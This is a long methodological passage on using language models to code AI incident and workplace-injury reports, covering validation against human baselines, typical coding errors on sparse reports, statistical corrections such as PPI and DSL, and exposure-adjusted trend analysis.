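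Four models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) scored below chance on the EU risk level. MIT thinks models had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart. It had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus labels, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. MIT tested each separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

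MIT also ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94%, and Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Like agreement between coders, consistency doesn't show that the codes are right.

MIT concludes that its models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and are a viable way to scale up the tracker. The pilot is too small to support the claim about accuracy. If a model gets nine of ten incidents right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%. With 180 right out of 200, the interval would run from about 85% to 93%. The ten severity ratings per incident don't solve this problem, because all ten depend on the same reports.

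The result for the revised prompt is even weaker evidence, because MIT tested the prompt on the same ten incidents it had used to revise it. Opus 4.6 had access to the models' differences from the consensus, so its clarifications may fit those incidents better than new ones. Choosing the best of several prompts also favors one that happened to do well on this sample.

The human baseline is also easier to beat than it looks. It measures how often two people agree, while the models' scores measure agreement with a label that the two people corrected together. If two coders each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on only 68% of reports. If their discussion then always produces the right answer, a model that is right 70% of the time will beat the human baseline, though it is less accurate than either coder. A fairer test would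 compare the model with each reviewer's original answers, or measure the accuracy of people who had no part in the consensus.

The baseline of 0.31 for harm severity suggests that the rules need work before anyone automates them. Mylius's earlier spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed by one or two points from a human's for about 20% of incidents. MIT's causal fields record only the entity, intent and timing, so the strong causal results don't mean that models can diagnose causes. A coder who entered "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment" for every incident in the database would match about 75% of the tracker's existing causal codes.

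MIT acknowledges much of this. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, and lists the small sample and the use of only two reviewers as limitations. It plans to run a larger validation study, recode the whole database with the new model and prompt, and keep a set of human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker as it changes. Future versions might score how relevant every category is instead of choosing one, which would suit incidents that fit several. For now, the pilot is a reasonable basis for replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6, but gives little idea of how many of the new codes will be wrong.

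*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* is a better example for the larger study to follow, though it concerns cancer scans. Two people independently coded 400 reports, and the researchers calculated accuracy on 300 set aside for testing. They also decided beforehand how far below human accuracy a model could acceptably fall. In recording where cancer had spread, people were right 98.4% of the time and the best model 97.6%. A simple baseline still helps in interpreting these figures, because entering "absent" every time would have been right for 93% of the items.

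### Ten years of automatic injury coding

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has been doing this kind of work the longest. It first used software only to review the codes staff had assigned to its injury survey, and in 2014 it began to let the software assign some codes. The early programs used logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each code from the words in the narrative. According to Oh, the bureau moved to neural networks in 2018 and to an adapted open-source language model in 2021.

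*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau tested an early neural network. Measure, an economist there, took a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011 and hid their codes. Three experts from different regions recoded each case without discussing it, and experts in the national office settled the disagreements. On average, the regional experts agreed with each other on only 70.4% of codes. Some cases had no obvious code, such as a "firefighter/paramedic" in a scheme that has separate codes for the two jobs.

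The settled codes served as the standard for both the software's codes and the original manual codes, which had already been through automatic checks and state and national review.

| Field | Manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
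| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |

The neural network was more accurate than the manual coding process, even though most of the 1.2 million cases it learned from had been coded by that same process. Different coders probably make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out over so many cases. But the network would learn any mistake that most coders shared.

Most errors in event codes were in the finer detail of the code. When Measure counted only the first two digits, accuracy rose to 82.1% for the manual process and 86.7% for the network. Rare codes were a bigger problem. On a score that gives every event code equal weight, however rare, the network got 44.4 out of 100 and the manual process got 32.2. Someone looking for an unusual cause should therefore expect more errors than the overall accuracy suggests.

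The Bureau of Labor Statistics gradually increased its use of the software. The table shows the percentage of codes the software assigned each survey year, from the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
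| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 59 | 74 | 0 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 |

The figures for every injury field fell in 2023, when the bureau switched to the new version of OIICS, while the figure for occupation, which uses a separate classification, rose. Measure had predicted in 2017 that new categories would leave the software with too few examples to learn from, and that people might have to code by hand until there were more. The bureau's table doesn't include a reason for the dip in 2020.

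A language model with the codebook in its prompt can apply new categories on the first day, without training on a million old cases. People still have to recode the held-out sample under the new rules to measure how well the model applies them.

### Which codes a person should check

The bureau's software assigns a code if its estimated probability of being right is above a set threshold. Otherwise, a person codes the case. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure recommends choosing the threshold by trying every value from 0 to 100% on cases with known answers and keeping the one that gives the best combined result from software and human coding.

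An invented example with 100 reports shows why the best value is usually somewhere in between:

| Model's probability | Reports | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 57 | 48 |
| Medium | 20 | 14 | 15 |
| Low | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The model alone would get 79 right and people alone 75. If people code only the low-probability reports, the total rises to 83. If they also code the medium ones, it rises to 84, but they have to read twice as many reports to get one more right. People also find the low-probability reports harder, so they may still code them incorrectly.

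This method works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that codes with an estimated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. According to Measure, the bureau's probabilities were roughly calibrated. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) points out that studies of language models as coders have reported agreement with human labels rather than calibration. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) describes injury-coding systems that use other signs of doubt, sending cases to experts when several models disagree or when the ranking of likely codes is unclear.

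Krifors and colleagues ran their prompt three times on each report and followed each run with a second prompt that had the model criticize its own answer, which gave six classifications per report. They suggest trusting the majority classification when the split is 6–0 or 5–1 and sending the report to a person when it is 4–2 or 3–3. *Listening to the Workforce* (2026), a study of construction workers' social media posts, applied a similar test to its whole method by coding 50 items three times and requiring at least 90% of the codes to be identical.

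Repeated runs reveal ambiguous reports better than they reveal the model's factual errors. In one of the Swedish reports, the model didn't count the antiseptic chlorhexidine as a medication, and it could have made that mistake in all six runs. People should therefore also check a random sample of the codes on which all the runs agree.

A model's confidence can also be misleading on unfamiliar reports. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, trained small classifiers on more than 100,000 US reports of severe injuries to assign broad OIICS codes. The classifiers reached 75% accuracy on 100 records that the researchers took from another database and labeled themselves. The researchers also scored each narrative's quality by how strongly the classifiers favored one code over the others. The score was meaningful on the original database but distorted on fatal accidents in the other one,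 which were unlike the reports used for training. Smetana and colleagues warn that such a score shows only how strongly a model favors an answer. For AI incidents, a confidence threshold that works for news stories may fail for user complaints, so each kind of source needs its own held-out sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also keeps checking its software after it is in use, by holding back some cases for people to code.

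### Sorting health and safety reports is easier than explaining them

In their final test, Krifors and colleagues used 200 new reports that two pharmacists had coded independently. In 96.0% of cases, the model agreed with the pharmacists on whether a report concerned a medication error, but it agreed with them on the type of error, such as prescribing or dispensing, in only 76.5%. Krifors and colleagues say the model matched or surpassed human experts, but they don't report how often the two pharmacists agreed with each other, so readers can't compare the model with a single pharmacist.

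In workplace safety, *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 89% accuracy in sorting accident reports into 43 scenarios. The study's author alone assigned the comparison labels, so this figure has no human baseline either. Researchers can also use models to check existing codes. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, a model chose from a list of 487 codes to recode reports of device problems, without seeing the manufacturers' codes.

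These tasks mainly involve recognizing what happened. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out why it happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 3 read the narratives of 19 radiotherapy incidents and wrote root cause analyses. Two medical physicists from a panel of five then compared each analysis with one written by a national group of experts.

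On average, the models found between 69% and 80% of the causes in the experts' analyses. Between 61% and 70% of the causes the models listed were in those analyses. The physicists also accepted many of the others, and judged 92% of Gemini's causes to be correct. But they had not investigated the incidents, so they could not tell whether a plausible cause had actually contributed to one.

The models also added details that the narratives didn't support, in 11% of cases for Gemini and 61% for o3. Wang and colleagues describe most of these additions as minor explanatory details that would not have changed the recommended actions. Such additions may be acceptable in a draft for a safety committee, but they are a more serious problem when coding causes, because the entry should have been "not stated".

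One of the 19 narratives described a routine alert during treatment, with no harm and no workflow failure. Three models gave causes for it anyway. The fourth gave no root cause analysis and failed every measure in the evaluation, although expert reviewers later confirmed that its interpretation of the case was correct. A prompt that asks for causes should therefore allow the answer that there was no failure, and the scoring should accept that answer when it is correct.

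## How thin reports and coding errors distort the counts

When three models gave causes for a radiotherapy alert that involved no failure, each added a code for something that never happened. Most public narratives are sparse, and coders working from sparse text tend to err in one direction, either inventing more causes than they miss or missing more than they invent, so their errors don't cancel out in the counts.

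### Five ways to misread a sparse report

When a report omits a detail, a coder may fill in the usual one. For example, if a report says only that an agent deleted a customer table, a coder may enter "unneeded access to live data" because other agents that did this had more access than they needed. Language models are good at this kind of reconstruction. In an example from *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025), researchers corrupted most of a description of a pet called Jack Jack, and a model inferred its likely character from what it knew about cats. Such a guess may help repair a damaged record, but in an incident database it would be a false finding. *Beyond Facts* (2025) reports that models asked to use an article missing from the prompt tended to assume it was there, and sometimes invented one. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment*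 (2025) lists a similar error, which it calls a premature decision, in reading patients' records.

Coders may be tempted to use what they already know about famous incidents. Given a two-line summary of Lemkin's case that doesn't mention the shared database, a coder might still record it as a cause. The code would be right, but famous incidents would seem to have better-documented causes than obscure ones. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) found that models filled in missing values better for well-known public datasets than for private ones, which suggests that they were partly relying on memory. Asking coders to quote the report doesn't rule this out, because a model can answer from memory and then look for matching text to cite, as *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes.

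Names also sway people. In an Austrian experiment, coders rated political statements more positively when the statements carried the Greens' name and more negatively when they carried the far-right FPÖ's. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) adapted the test for four language models, showing each model 200 statements with each of four party names and with no name. Incident coders can run a similar test by changing the company's name in a report and checking whether the coding changes.

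A journalist's framing can also affect which cause a coder records. Coders may choose "ignored instructions" after reading a headline about a "rogue" agent, but "weak access controls" after reading one about a careless startup, even if both describe the same deletion. Small differences in wording matter most when the report only hints at the cause. *G-SHARE* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing human factors in event reports and attributes some of the method's remaining errors to such hints. The method also confused violations by staff with deficiencies in management, because the distinction often depended on subtle cues about whether the procedure or the operator was at fault.

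Some coding schemes force a choice because they have no code for reports that fit none of the categories. Adding one may not fully solve the problem. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), 28 models averaged 0.738 on multiple-choice questions. Their average fell to 0.674 when "none of the above" was added as a wrong option, and to 0.350 when it was the right answer. A model may therefore ignore a "not stated" code even if the codebook offers one.

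A coder may cite a real quotation that doesn't support the code. *Listening Between the Lines* (2025) describes a model that labeled a podcast passage as being about security because it contained words such as "aircraft" and "war birds", although the speaker was describing an enjoyable flight in a wartime plane.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' quotations support their claims. They had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and support every claim with a quotation. A program checked whether each claim had a quotation that matched the source's wording, and another model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the others had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same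 guideline sections for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. An incident coder should likewise search the narrative again before rejecting a code, because the cause may be there even though the model quoted the wrong sentence.

| Error | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap with what is usual | Short reports yield nearly as many causes as long ones | Give the coder only the type of event; if the code stays the same, it may not depend on the narrative |
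| Using outside knowledge | Famous incidents get specific codes from brief summaries | Change names, dates and figures, then code again |
| Adopting a journalist's framing | The cause changes with the outlet | Code each outlet's report separately, or remove the commentary and code again |
| Being forced to choose | Hardly any "other" or "not stated" codes, or one broad category that keeps growing | Add reports with no stated cause and count how many receive one |
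| Quoting text that doesn't support the code | The quotation describes the event, or would fit several causes | Show a second coder only the quotation and the code's definition |

### How a stable cause can seem to decline

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a coder detects a cause. Sensitivity is the share of reports with the cause that the coder marks as having it, and specificity is the share of reports without the cause that the coder leaves unmarked.

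Suppose that 10% of incidents involve a certain cause, and a model codes 1,000 reports with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 80 of the 100 incidents with the cause and wrongly adds 45 of the other 900, so the coded share is 12.5%. The next year, the cause is just as common, but journalists write shorter reports and the model's sensitivity drops to 60%.

| | Longer reports | Shorter reports |
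|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Correct "yes" codes | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong "yes" codes | 45 | 45 |
| Coded share | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Corrected with 80% sensitivity | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Corrected with each year's own sensitivity | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The corrections in the last two rows use this formula:

true share = (coded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the longer reports this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. For the shorter ones, the old sensitivity gives 0.055 / 0.75, or 7.3%, and the new one gives 0.055 / 0.55, or 10%.

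In this case, an outdated correction is worse than none. The true share did not change, but the raw share falls by 16%, and the share adjusted with the outdated correction falls by 27%. Someone who measured the model's accuracy once and applied the result every year would report the larger false decline, and would probably trust it more because it had been corrected.

Rare causes are even harder to count accurately. If the cause were present in 1% of incidents, the model with 80% sensitivity would code 5.75% of them, and only about one in seven of its "yes" codes would be right. The formula can also give a negative answer. With a specificity of 95%, this happens whenever the coded share is below 5%, which can easily occur by chance in a small collection.

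Measuring a model's sensitivity requires people to code many reports. If a cause is present in 10% of reports, a random sample of 200 would contain about 20 with that cause. If the model found 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. The sample would be too small to distinguish a true sensitivity of 80% from one of 60%.

The people who code the sample also need better sources than the model had. If a short report leaves out the cause, a person who reads the same report will miss it too, and the model's measured sensitivity won't reflect the omission. Coders could estimate the loss by cutting detailed reports to the length of the short ones and coding both versions. They could then measure sensitivity separately for each level of detail. A reliable version of the narrative-quality score that Smetana and colleagues tested would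 help sort reports into those levels.

Published trends rarely come with yearly estimates of sensitivity, the share of incidents with a given cause that the coding detects. In MIT's incident tracker, the share of incidents coded as caused by lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. MIT warns that the reports vary in detail, that misclassifications probably remain, and that readers should treat such patterns as indicative. Its pilot covered only ten incidents, far too few to estimate sensitivity for each year, so it is unknown how much of the fall, if any, comes from changes in how the reports were written.

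### Correcting the counts for 6,639 incidents

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, tried to correct for coding errors in a large collection of incident reports. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the top ten security risks for software built on language models. Lambros and Wilson help run that project, and they did the analysis before the 2026 list came out in August to compare the experts' ranking with real incidents.

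Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently classified 6,639 incidents into 20 entries, which included candidates for the new list as well as the existing ten. Public databases of software vulnerabilities supplied 6,297 of the incidents. The other 342 came from AIAAIC and read like news. Lambros and Wilson sorted the results into three tiers:

- **Agree:** all three models chose the same entry.
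- **Split:** two models agreed and one differed.
- **Disagree:** each model chose a different entry.

The models could also label an incident "out of scope" when none of the 20 entries fitted, as with a biased hiring tool that doesn't use a language model. Lambros and Wilson count this label as a correct classification, not a failure to classify. The models' consensus labelled 2,394 incidents out of scope, more than a third of the total. Lambros and Wilson also evaluate a base classifier that never uses this label, although about 38% of the incidents in a human-checked sample fitted none of the entries. Correcting that classifier's counts for missed cases can't restore the out-of-scope category.

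Lambros and Wilson corrected each entry's count for precision, the share of incidents filed under an entry that belong there, and for recall (also called sensitivity), the share of true cases that are found. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that software uses to search text. In simplified form, the correction multiplies the count by precision and divides it by recall. If a model files 200 incidents under an entry with 13% precision, about 26 belong there. If those 26 are half of the true cases, the corrected count is 52.

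Lambros and Wilson write that entries with low precision get large upward corrections, but this seems mistaken. Wrong entries inflate a count, so correcting for them can only reduce it, and the increase has to come from low recall. Their statistical model also carries the uncertainty in precision and recall through to the ranking, so some entries could plausibly occupy any of ten or more places.

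The measurements are weakest for the news-style reports, which most resemble what AI incident coders usually have to work with. All 323 separate hand checks of precision used the vulnerability databases, so for the news-style reports Lambros and Wilson had to start by assuming that any precision from 0 to 100% was equally likely. For 16 of the 20 entries, they also had no direct measurement of recall on these reports and assumed it was about 1%. A recall of 1% would mean multiplying a count by 100, so the assumption could easily affect the adjusted count more than the incidents themselves do. Incidents and experts differ most on misinformation, which ranks second by incidents and thirteenth by expert vote. Its high rank by incidents depends on these news-style reports.

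The human-checked sample has problems too. One reviewer coded 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The reviewer's first answers differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final answers differed in 553 cases (46%). The reviewer may have used the votes to correct mistakes or may have been swayed by them, and only a second reviewer could help show which. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that relying on one reviewer is the main limitation, and they published the first answers, the votes and the final decisions so that others can check them.

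The order of the entries is more dependable than the counts. The base classifier's ranking correlated at 0.918 with the ranking from the reviewer's final codes. If readers trust the reviewer, that is good evidence of which entries are common among vulnerability reports, but it doesn't give a reliable count of incidents for each.

### Why models that agree may share an error

Lambros and Wilson treat agreement among all three models as a sign of confidence. This would be justified if the models made their mistakes independently. The majority vote of three independent models, each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, would be right about 90% of the time. If the models always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 80% of the time.

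Real models' errors are partly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so using three of the best models may offer less protection against coding errors than it seems to.

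A larger panel of models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

Thin incident reports probably make shared errors more likely, because the models all lack the same information and have learned from similar text which explanations are common. If a report records only that an agent deleted a database, three models could all code the cause as excessive permissions without evidence.

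Disagreement between models can help identify reports that are hard to code. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% on texts where the models disagreed. This supports sending reports to a person when models disagree.

### Correcting a count with a few human codes

Statisticians have developed methods that use every code from the model, plus a smaller number of human codes to remove the model's bias. For a simple share, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) (PPI) works like this:

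estimated share = model's share in all reports + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model finds a cause in 10.5% of 10,000 reports. People code a random 400 of them and find the cause in 44 (11.0%), while the model found it in 46 of the same 400 (11.5%). Correcting the model's overall share by this difference gives an estimate of 10.5 + 11.0 − 11.5 = 10.0%, compared with 11.0% from the human codes alone. The model's codes help because it found the cause more often in the sample than in the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many reports with the cause.

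*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for how many human codes this saves. The rule applies to PPI++, a version that gives the model's codes less weight when they match the human codes poorly. If there are far more model codes than human codes, the number of human codes needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the two sets of codes.

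In the earlier example, people would have to code about 384 reports by hand to estimate a 10% share to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. The table shows what the rule implies for a model with 95% specificity.

| Model's sensitivity | R² | Human codes needed with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (longer reports) | 0.46 | about 206 |
| 60% (shorter reports) | 0.29 | about 273 |

Thin reports therefore also make the model less useful. For a cause with a true share of 1%, R² is only about 0.10 even at 80% sensitivity, so PPI++ would save about a tenth of the human work. The original PPI, which always gives the model's codes full weight, would need about five times as many human codes as using no model. Many causes of AI incidents are rare, so the original PPI is a poor choice for estimating their shares.

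PPI can also do worse than human codes alone when the model is poor or there are too few unlabeled items. *Prediction-Powered Inference* reports a test on deforestation in which a poor model raised the number of human labels needed to detect an effect from 35 to 40. In another test, on proteins, there were only 1,000 unlabeled items, and the number rose from 652 to 869.

PPI++ was meant to avoid such losses, but it estimates the model's quality from the same small human-coded sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this can make the estimate worse than using human codes alone. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the model's codes and the human ones is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human codes. With 27 human codes, the correlation has to exceed 0.2. Yes/no codes need a different calculation, and a sample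 of 27 might not include a rare cause. Using the same sample to set the weight and calculate the share also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the sample, so that each half sets the weight for the other, deals with this.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) is meant for regressions, such as a test of whether shared databases are more common in incidents at small companies. Researchers set in advance each report's chance of going to a human coder. DSL then predicts the human code for every report from the model's code and other facts, such as the length of the text. If a person has coded the report, DSL takes the human code minus the prediction, divides it by the report's chance of selection, and adds the result to the prediction. If one report in ten goes to a person, each difference is multiplied by ten, because it represents that report and nine others that no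 person coded.

This lets researchers have people code, for example, half of the short reports and a tenth of the long ones. But every report needs some chance of being selected. If people code only the reports on which models disagree, the project can't use DSL to correct the errors on which the models agree.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI and DSL on four collections of text. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes, so 200 is a sensible minimum. Above that, both were on average more accurate than using the same number of expert codes alone, and DSL was usually better than PPI. On one collection, though, DSL did worse than the expert codes alone, and the researchers could not explain why.

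These methods treat the human codes as correct. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced DSL, lists this among its limitations. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extended DSL to the common situation where two people code a sample and an expert settles only some of the cases. Their method uses the settled cases to correct the two people's codes, then uses those to correct the model's codes. In their experiments, it reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the settled cases alone.

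The method also requires the expert to review a random selection of the cases on which the two people agreed, while many projects review only the disagreements. It also needs many items. One of the experiments simulated 50,000, of which people coded about 5,000. The AI Incident Database is far smaller, so for a single important cause it may be simpler to have people code every incident.

Even a perfect correction estimates only what careful people would have coded. Chew and Williams say their target is the label the adjudicators' rules would produce. If the narratives leave out the cause, all of these methods will converge on a count that leaves it out too.

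### When the model or prompt changes the conclusion

Someone who codes the same reports with another model or a reworded prompt may reach a different conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, and used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether a certain theme is more common in one party's manifestos than in another's. Then they compared the conclusions with those from human codes.

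When models coded the text, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models and half with the smallest. The models missed real differences more often than they found false ones. The best models were from GPT-4o's generation. Today's should do better, since errors became less common as models became more capable. But on one task, a model coded with 96% accuracy and still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion also had no clear relationship to how well human coders agreed, so a high kappa between people doesn't make it safe to hand the task to a model.

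A dishonest researcher could exploit this. By choosing among the models and prompts they tested, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference in 94.4% of the cases where none existed, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences.

The same study also tested corrections using between 25 and 1,000 human codes. With 100 human codes and no model, false positives occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when human and model codes were mixed without a correction. DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human codes alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20%.

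This result and the finding that PPI and DSL beat human codes alone seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the right value, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often a result fell on the wrong side of a significance threshold. The first measure is more relevant to estimating how common a cause is in an incident database, and a corrected estimate from a few hundred human codes is reasonable for that purpose. For a claim that one kind of system fails more often than another, Baumann and colleagues' result is a good reason to rely on human codes where possible.

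Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing any results, and publishing the results from every combination tried. Incident coders could do this by running two or three models with a few wordings of the codebook. If unneeded access to live data becomes more common from one period to the next in one model's codes but not in another's, the increase may come from the choice of model. People then need to code a sample from both periods before anyone reports the increase.

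## Drawing conclusions about causes and trends

Suppose people code reports sampled from both periods and confirm that unneeded access to live data now appears in more reports. The increase could mean that more agents were running or that people were more likely to write about their failures, so it doesn't by itself show that agents have become more dangerous.

### Three reasons for a rising count

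Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats rising counts like these as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. That may be true, but the counts alone can't show it. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count combines three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

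Epidemiologists call the amount of use "exposure". The count rose by a factor of about 2.4 between 2023 and 2025, and very different changes could have caused the increase.

| Explanation | Use | Harm per use | Share recorded | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reporting | ×1 | ×1 | ×2.4 | ×2.4 |
| More use of safer systems | ×4 | ×0.6 | ×1 | ×2.4 |
| More dangerous systems | ×1 | ×2.4 | ×1 | ×2.4 |
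| A mixture | ×2 | ×0.8 | ×1.5 | ×2.4 |

The share of incidents recorded can change quickly because an incident has to pass several hurdles to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record and disclose it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the remaining cases pass each hurdle, 1.6% of cases enter the database. If 60% pass each hurdle, 4.7% do, so the count triples even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

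The bias can also reverse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that growing public attention brings more reports into the AIID, usually while AI use is growing too. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would once have made the news. Companies' own counts have a similar weakness, because the number of accounts a company bans depends partly on how much it spends looking for abuse.

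Comparisons between industries or types of harm have the same problem, even within a single year. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 incidents affecting US workers in the OECD's AIM, linked to 6,744 news reports. The press covered some incidents, such as the Hollywood strikes, very heavily, regardless of how exposed each industry's workers were to AI. Jiao and colleagues expect their collection to undercount slow harms to children, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce an event to report.

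Some of this distortion can be corrected. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates how long incidents take to reach the AIID and adjusts for the delay, which otherwise makes the counts for recent months too low. It also uses Google search data to separate changes in attention from changes in risk. The separation is only approximate, because a real increase in harm also makes people search more.

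### Separate estimates of harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" They call this SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
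2. Combine partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates. Analysts can decline to draw a conclusion about a trend when the evidence is insufficient, just as coders record "not stated" when a report doesn't give the information they need.

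The question falls into one of four categories, depending on whether exposure is rising or falling and whether harm per unit of exposure is rising or falling.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs targeted protection |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue what works |

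If either direction is too uncertain, the trend is "unclassifiable". The categories don't measure the size of a problem. Harm can be large and growing in a trend classified as "mitigating" if exposure is growing faster.

### The case of chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations each year involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

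The AIID alone doesn't support a trend from 2024 to 2025. Its two matching entries for 2024 described two cases, while its 12 for 2025 stood for an estimated 10,000 to 110,000 cases, nearly all from two composites. That would be at least a 5,000-fold increase, but one of the composites was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which isn't a count of harmful replies. Mengesha and colleagues' own procedure also calls for abstaining when either period has fewer than three matching entries, as 2024 does.

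Mengesha and colleagues therefore combined other sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applied OpenAI's 0.15% rate to all of them. They used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate that 60% of replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

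| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Conversations with undesirable replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | ×0.56 |

(The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

This makes the trend "mitigating". To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation, assuming that the true harm figures were probably within a factor of 2 of the estimates and the true exposure figures within a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

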